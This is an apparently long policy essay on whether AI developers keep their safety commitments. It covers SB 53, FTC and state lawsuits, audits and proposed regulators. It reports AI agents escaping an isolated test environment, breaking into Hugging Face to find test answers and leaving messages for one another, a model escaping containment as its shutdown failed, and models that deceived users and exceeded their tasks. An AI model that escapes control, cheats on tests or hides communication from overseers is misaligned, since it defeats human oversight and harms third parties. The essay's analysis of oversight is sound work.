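On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back.

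OpenAI gave up a valuable release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety reason. It is also unclear which published threshold the model failed. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model, but is weaker evidence that a written promise made it do so.

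### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during safety tests. The companies had not clearly promised that this would never happen, so not every incident broke a commitment. The incidents still show how quickly developers notice that their controls have failed, and how quickly they tell the public.

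The most serious incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. They also left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

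| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff on duty let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the server fails, and later rebuilds the server |
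| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the warnings it had missed |

The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face after 5 days and of OpenAI's role after 10. Those disclosures came 51 and 56 days after the first unauthorised use of the internet. About three months passed before the public learned that OpenAI staff had noticed the problem in May.

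Hugging Face reported the attack first. It reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the agents but did not know whose model had carried them out, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made its first public statement five days later (OpenAI, 2026). It then worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, while the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. The attack received much more outside scrutiny than most of the privacy breaches did in their first two months.

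OpenAI's delay had more to do with communication and limited monitoring than with a lack of evidence. The leaders who handled the July investigation did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered most dangerous, but not every test in which a model could use tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely checking agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". Facebook's staff had likewise noticed problems years before the company acted on them.

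Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reported three in July, and Axios wrote that Anthropic's models could reach the internet because somebody had given them access by mistake. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during a routine test, and OpenAI published an account of incidents during outside testing. So many disclosures within a few weeks suggest that the Hugging Face case prompted companies to search their records, or to publish what they already knew.

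The lag of about two months is far shorter than the median of about three years in the privacy cases. But the agents had attacked a company with its own security staff, its own records and a strong reason to investigate. Privacy breaches that outsiders could observe also came to light sooner than the rest. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outside company would have raised the alarm. Skipping a promised test or ignoring its result also leaves no outside victim to investigate, so that kind of breach could stay hidden for much longer.

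Companies sometimes disclose failures that only they could have seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to another model because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

In August OpenAI set itself a much faster standard for catching such failures. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models and published an incident report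 before the end of the month.

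## What happens when law takes up a voluntary AI commitment

When Google published a safety report three weeks late in 2025, it risked criticism but not a fine. Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The FTC can also treat a false safety claim as deception, as it has long done with privacy promises. Neither the California law nor the FTC's authority over deception has yet led to a publicly announced penalty for a broken AI safety commitment. But California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under older state laws, and the FTC is investigating several companies.

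| Question | SB 53 | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case? | California's attorney general | The FTC |
| What is a violation? | Not following the framework, missing a required report, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | A statement likely to mislead customers on something that matters to them, or an unfair practice |
| What does a first violation cost? | Up to $1 million | Usually an order without a fine |
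| Can a company weaken a promise first? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Mostly yes |

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a highly capable model can fall below that line if it is trained efficiently. The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the theft of model weights. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

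Suppose a developer writes that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and then skips the test for one release. The attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that any customer relied on the promise or that the model was dangerous. If the developer had written only that it "may" consult outside experts, skipping the test would not have been a violation.

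The developer could also delete the promise. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The 30 days start when the change is made, so a developer could apparently drop the test, release the model and publish the new text four weeks later.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban also covers statements outside the framework, so it can apply to claims in a developer's voluntary policies.

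Under SB 53, the penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. OpenAI, with reported revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter, takes in that much about every 20 minutes. The total could be larger if a court counted many violations, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

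- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

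The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have qualified. It caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived OpenAI and whether the escape raised the risk of a catastrophe. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

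Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not learn of it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The law may therefore shorten the detection lag for regulators without shortening it much for everyone else.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed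 the employee anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Journalists exposed most of the well-known privacy breaches, and former staff revealed OpenAI's problems with its computing pledge by talking to the press. The law would give little protection to someone who did the same.

### The missing risk tiers

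In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under SB 53. The framework sorts models into three tiers of danger. For example, a Tier 3 model in the cyber category can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework has separate tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

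The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), the full GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September). Her article describes tiers in four categories, but OpenAI's framework has them in only three because the company calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, "exploratory".

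OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices fit particular laws.

If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have failed to follow its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have failed to publish the results of its assessments, as SB 53 requires. But OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches. It never explicitly promised to publish the tier, so a court would have to decide whether a summary can leave it out.

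The omission makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and its definition of "Critical" is almost the same as the definition of Tier 3.

Loss of control is a more serious gap because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI did publish some related evidence in its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. But a model that behaves better than an older one may still be able to evade monitoring, which is part of what the tiers are meant to measure.

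The Midas Project has a good case that OpenAI did not do what an ordinary reader of the framework would expect. Its legal case is weaker because OpenAI's qualified wording gives the company a plausible defence. The attorney general has not announced any action over the missing tiers.

### Earlier disputes in 2026

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February, about a week after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

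OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It had also said that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

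The Midas Project also questioned Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think that month. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the group's research, reports that the updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests.

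Outsiders raised the GPT-5.3-Codex problem within days because they could compare two public documents. A decision on whether OpenAI broke the law will take much longer, if it comes at all. In the privacy cases, the median time from exposure to settlement was about 20 months, so ten months without a result is not evidence that the state has cleared OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

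California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet.

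The complaint's first page lists California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state probably chose these older laws partly because they reach harms far smaller than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also let Bonta challenge OpenAI's public assurances and conduct, regardless of what the company wrote in its framework.

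Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The public learned from internal documents what Facebook's staff knew about its broken privacy promise, so the dispute over access to OpenAI's internal documents could decide how much the public learns from this case.

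Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, but some are suing under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups are seeking a court order rather than damages.

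### The FTC investigation

On 30 September, a day after the technology executives signed their voluntary accord at the White House, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations, but declined to say more (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)).

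Other details come from one unnamed person quoted in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026). The person said each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also reportedly plans to send demands to outside AI organisations and make top executives testify. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

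To win a deception case, the FTC would first have to identify a specific claim, such as OpenAI's alleged assurance that it tested models under constant oversight.

1. The FTC would have to find the exact words and show that they reached customers. The reported request for marketing materials would help with this.
2. It would have to show that the words were misleading. OpenAI has already said that it did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.
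3. It would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A business that lets an OpenAI agent work on its network has good reason to care whether OpenAI can contain its agents. OpenAI could answer that the agents that escaped ran on experimental models, which no customer could buy.

This case would be easier than one about a promise to test for biological weapons, because the customer bears part of the risk. The FTC could also call OpenAI's testing unfair, but it would then have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The FTC can win an unfairness case without proving a broken promise, so a win would be little evidence of whether voluntary commitments bind companies.

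The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force that agreed on deadlines with the companies for their voluntary accord. The threat of an FTC case may give him more influence over those pledges. It could also lead the government to accept new promises instead of determining whether the companies kept the old ones.

Another case is closer to the privacy model, because the people who heard the promise are also the people it was meant to protect. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

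### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's recent revenue, 3% would be about $800 million.

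The code also sets an outside standard, whereas under SB 53 California can only require a company to follow its own framework. Signatories to the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, defined as one that goes beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). The phrase is open to argument, but a regulator can use it to reject a framework that is too weak.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as "recent and pending" legislation that OpenAI, in June 2026, wanted to turn into a federal framework. No developer is yet known to have faced a case under the New York or Illinois law.

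### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

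OpenAI's documents follow a similar pattern. OpenAI made the promise behind its August 2026 pause in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and it does not promise to pause at Tier 3 in its legal framework. In the legal framework, it promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not tie specific safeguards to tiers.

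OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents. The Preparedness Framework uses its own definitions of severe risk and applies regardless of how much computing a model needed, while the laws have specific definitions and thresholds. The legal framework also adds tiers for loss of control.

The timing makes it harder to blame California's SB 53 for the weakening of the voluntary policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened theirs months before the state passed the law. Anthropic weakened its policy after the law took effect, but by then it had a separate framework for legal compliance. Competition explains all three changes better than fear of the law's $1 million fine.

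The evidence supports a narrower version of the argument. Two leading developers have kept their most demanding promises out of the document that California can enforce. Two developers are a small sample, and the account of Anthropic's framework comes from a critic. But the pattern fits what happened when California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and many companies wrote that they ignored it.

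Precise promises are also riskier for the companies that make them. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it. The company would have been much harder to challenge if it had promised only "appropriate" honesty.

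Enforcement may distort how companies judge their models as well as how they write their commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A legal penalty could add to that pressure wherever a safeguard depends on the developer's own finding. For GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a safeguard depended on whether OpenAI judged that the model could work independently for long, and OpenAI decided it could not.

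The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of fixed standards, arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose the right ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical rules, but suggests that independent experts could write them under government supervision, as they do for company accounts. That would preserve most of the flexibility Ball wants and let someone other than the developer decide when assigning a risk tier is "appropriate and practicable".

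## Which parts of a safety framework an outsider can check

California can penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but somebody first has to find out, and how hard that is depends on the clause. Anyone can see whether a developer published a report when it launched a model. Checking whether the developer ran a test it had promised requires access to internal records. No current method can establish that a developer has made the risk of a catastrophe small enough. Promises to hold back a dangerous model usually depend on that kind of judgement, so some of the most important promises are the hardest to check.

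### Eight clauses from current frameworks

The clauses in the table come from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and *Preparedness Framework*, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework as Gallagher describes it. An "auditor" here is any outsider the developer allows to examine its internal records and systems.

| Clause | Who can check it | Evidence needed | Closest privacy promise |
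|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: publish details of its risk assessments when a model launches | Anyone | The launch date and the document | Posting a privacy policy |
| Anthropic: publish regular Risk Reports | Anyone | The dates of the reports | Renewing a Safe Harbor declaration every year |
| Google: run evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities | An auditor | Dated test records for each version | Keeping a privacy policy accurate as an app changes |
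| Anthropic: keep its filters against weapons requests at least as robust as the first ones | An auditor | The same attacks, run against the old and new filters | Honouring an opt-out signal |
| OpenAI: encrypt unreleased model weights and restrict access to them | An auditor | Settings, access logs and attempted break-ins | Zoom's end-to-end encryption |
| OpenAI: present material changes to its framework to a board committee | An auditor | The committee's papers and minutes | Facebook's board privacy committee, which an FTC order required |
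| OpenAI: hold back a "High" capability model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Nobody at present | An agreed measure of the remaining risk | Taking "reasonable" care of personal data |
| Anthropic: be able to argue strongly that its AI will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier | Nobody at present, beyond checking that the argument exists | Proof of how the model behaves in real use | Snapchat's claim that messages disappear for good |

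Anthropic describes the last of these as something it expects to achieve, not as a guarantee.

An outsider can confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic published their documents, but not that the documents are accurate. Anthropic also removes some details from its Risk Reports, including some about how it trains its models.

The evidence that a company has met a public goal can also be private. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. In April 2026 it marked as complete the goal of writing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards, and said the report had gone to company leadership on 29 March. Outsiders have only Anthropic's statement as evidence. But all its full-time employees receive the unredacted roadmap, so many of them could notice a false claim.

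### What an auditor could settle, and what nobody can

The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think was about Google's clause. Google argued that its evaluations of an earlier model still applied. An auditor could use dated records to establish which tests Google had run before the release, but would still have to decide whether the new capabilities were "meaningful". As Gallagher notes, no independent body settles such disagreements before a model is released.

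Anthropic's promise about its filters is easier to test, because the company tied it to a baseline. Outsiders can attack the filters in the public product, but a successful attack shows only a weakness, not a broken promise, because the original filters may have had the same weakness. An auditor with access to both versions could run 500 attacks against each. If 20 got past the old filters and 60 got past the new ones, Anthropic would struggle to argue that it had kept its promise.

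OpenAI pays outside firms to examine its security. It lists penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and audits against two widely used standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The penetration tests are better evidence because the testers attack the defences instead of checking a list of controls. Neither can prove that nobody has stolen the model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

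Anyone allowed to read the minutes could easily check whether OpenAI took a framework change to its board committee. But the clause requires so little that OpenAI could comply with it even if the committee asked no questions.

OpenAI's commitment to hold back a "High" model is harder to check. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. An auditor could confirm that each step took place without learning whether the risks were "sufficiently minimized".

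Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a biological weapon 1,000 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.003, so the result is still compatible with three failures per 1,000 attempts, or 3,000 per million. Testers can lower this limit by testing more, but only for the kinds of request they thought to try. Models also increasingly detect tests, which makes a passed test weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

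### What outside evaluators get today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 most outside evaluators had only the access available to any member of the public. A few had deeper access, usually for a few weeks, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could substantially influence the timing and scope of these assessments, and what the evaluators published.

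METR's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 is an example of such an arrangement. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning, which customers could not see in full, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Readers therefore cannot rule out that OpenAI removed something. METR deserves credit for disclosing this condition, because the report would otherwise have looked fully independent.

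METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models will sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, though they rank it at the lowest level of their scale.

The UK AI Security Institute has had more technical access in some projects. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute versions of its models without the usual refusals, let it switch individual protections off, and shown it the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse. With this access, testers can tell which protection stopped an attack and whether the others would have stopped it too. The institute is part of the British government, so it does not need fees from the companies it tests, but it relies on their cooperation because no British law obliges developers to give it access.

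Developers worry that evaluators could leak a model, while evaluators worry that developers could train a model on the test questions. To address both concerns, Anthropic and the institute ran an evaluation using software from the nonprofit OpenMined and a protected area of an Nvidia chip. According to Brundage and colleagues, this approach has so far worked only on small systems that no customer uses.

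The EU's code of practice is more specific about access. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal calculations and its reasoning. A company is exempt if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts or if an equally safe model already exists.

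OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary of how it follows this code. In the section on outside experts, however, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input. OpenAI may well meet the European requirement in practice, but a reader could not use this document to hold it to that requirement.

Outside testing can increase without becoming more independent. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that more companies were having their models evaluated, but called the external reviews "far from independent". Seven months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a diverse set of outside testers.

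Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects (Anthropic's list of policy updates). The approval requirement makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient reviewer, but it is much weaker than assigning reviewers at random, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

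### Audits with graded levels of assurance

An audit can be correct about what it covered and still mislead people about the company. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and finds it safe, while the developer's staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Anyone who took the audit as a verdict on the developer would be wrong. This matters in practice because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran partly on models that no customer could buy.

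Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much their conclusions cover, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
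| AAL-2 | Months | Logs, decision records, staff interviews, models with safeguards removed | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years, with continuous monitoring | Any model, record or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised hardware |

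"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, as PwC did when it assessed Facebook's privacy programme. They would also learn little about weight security, because an AAL-1 audit concentrates on a single product. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares its release decisions with its written rules. That would be enough to check most of the four clauses in the first table that need an auditor.

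The largest developers can easily afford audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Expertise and technology are scarcer than money. In January 2026 the researchers thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only with heavy investment.

The paper is less definite about who should pay for audits. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that companies be stopped from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but does not settle on one. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became standard. That is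 a reason to be careful with their forecasts of what auditors could soon do, though the paper states clearly what each level would miss.

### The auditors in the White House accord

Under the White House accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the company chooses the controls. Facebook's privacy assessments had the same design, so an auditor of an AI developer could miss a serious risk the way PwC missed the Cambridge Analytica leak. A smaller problem is that, under the deadlines Stan reports, a company can hire its auditor a month before it finishes the internal standards the auditor is supposed to check.

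The accord also leaves open how thorough the audit must be. Either a three-week review of one product or a year of full access might satisfy it.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying the companies are "really going to be policing each other". Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Rivals have the expertise to find each other's failures and a commercial reason to look. Google had both when it exposed Symantec's false website certificates, but it also had public logs to search and a browser that could reject the certificates. The accord doesn't give signatories evidence about each other or a way to act on it. They also share an interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

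### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers and is funded by them. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. Expulsion is a severe penalty because a firm generally has to belong to FINRA to sell securities to the public.

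The idea of a similar body for AI spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026) says in Lawfare that he proposed it in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* as a US-led standards body. Hassabis wanted the industry to fund it and a board of independent technical experts to review models. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the plan.

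The main advantage over the accord is that no evaluator would lose a client by reporting bad news if every developer paid into a common fund and the body assigned the evaluators. Both changes were among those that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. The body would also write the tests, so a developer could not choose an easy standard for itself. An industry that pays for its regulator may still come to control it. Hassabis's independent board is meant to prevent this, but whether it would succeed depends largely on who appoints its members.

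The body would also need legal power. The Trump administration was considering a version under the SEC because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to an industry regulator, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). But Congress wrote that authority for brokers and securities markets, so without a new law, an AI developer that failed the tests could probably leave the body and release its model anyway. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, outlines a fuller role in which accredited evaluators would test models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit whether developers followed their risk-management rules.

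It is also unclear what the public would see. In August the White House declined to publish the framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' warnings that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". There is good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the passing score or to what happens when a model fails.

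Another proposal would place outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed such evaluators in their development process, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside teams to get "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their commitments. Evaluators with this access could notice a skipped test while there was still time to act, instead of reconstructing events months later. But they might also come to identify with the colleagues they see every day.

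### "Trust but verify"

California's SB 53 takes a less intrusive approach. It trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify what developers claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The evidence gathered under SB 53 is supposed to inform stricter or better rules later.

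This is a sensible answer to uncertainty if the government does verify. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to hire any. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also call the level of detail in the frameworks an important early choice for the state. If California accepts words like "may" and "where appropriate", even a well-funded inspector will have little to verify.

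People who worked on the report have since moved to several of the organisations it concerns. One writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves, which also show that any independent auditor would have to recruit from a small pool of experts.

### Payment, access, publication and consequences

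The table applies the questions that separated good privacy checks from bad ones. For graded audits it uses AAL-2.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the checker can see | What is public | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and the UK institute today | Mainly donors for METR, taxpayers for the institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the agreement | Nothing fixed |
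| Graded audits | Not settled | Models, records and staff | A summary or redacted report | Nothing fixed |
| Accord auditors | The company | Not specified | Nothing required | The company's board committee should see that it fixes the problem |
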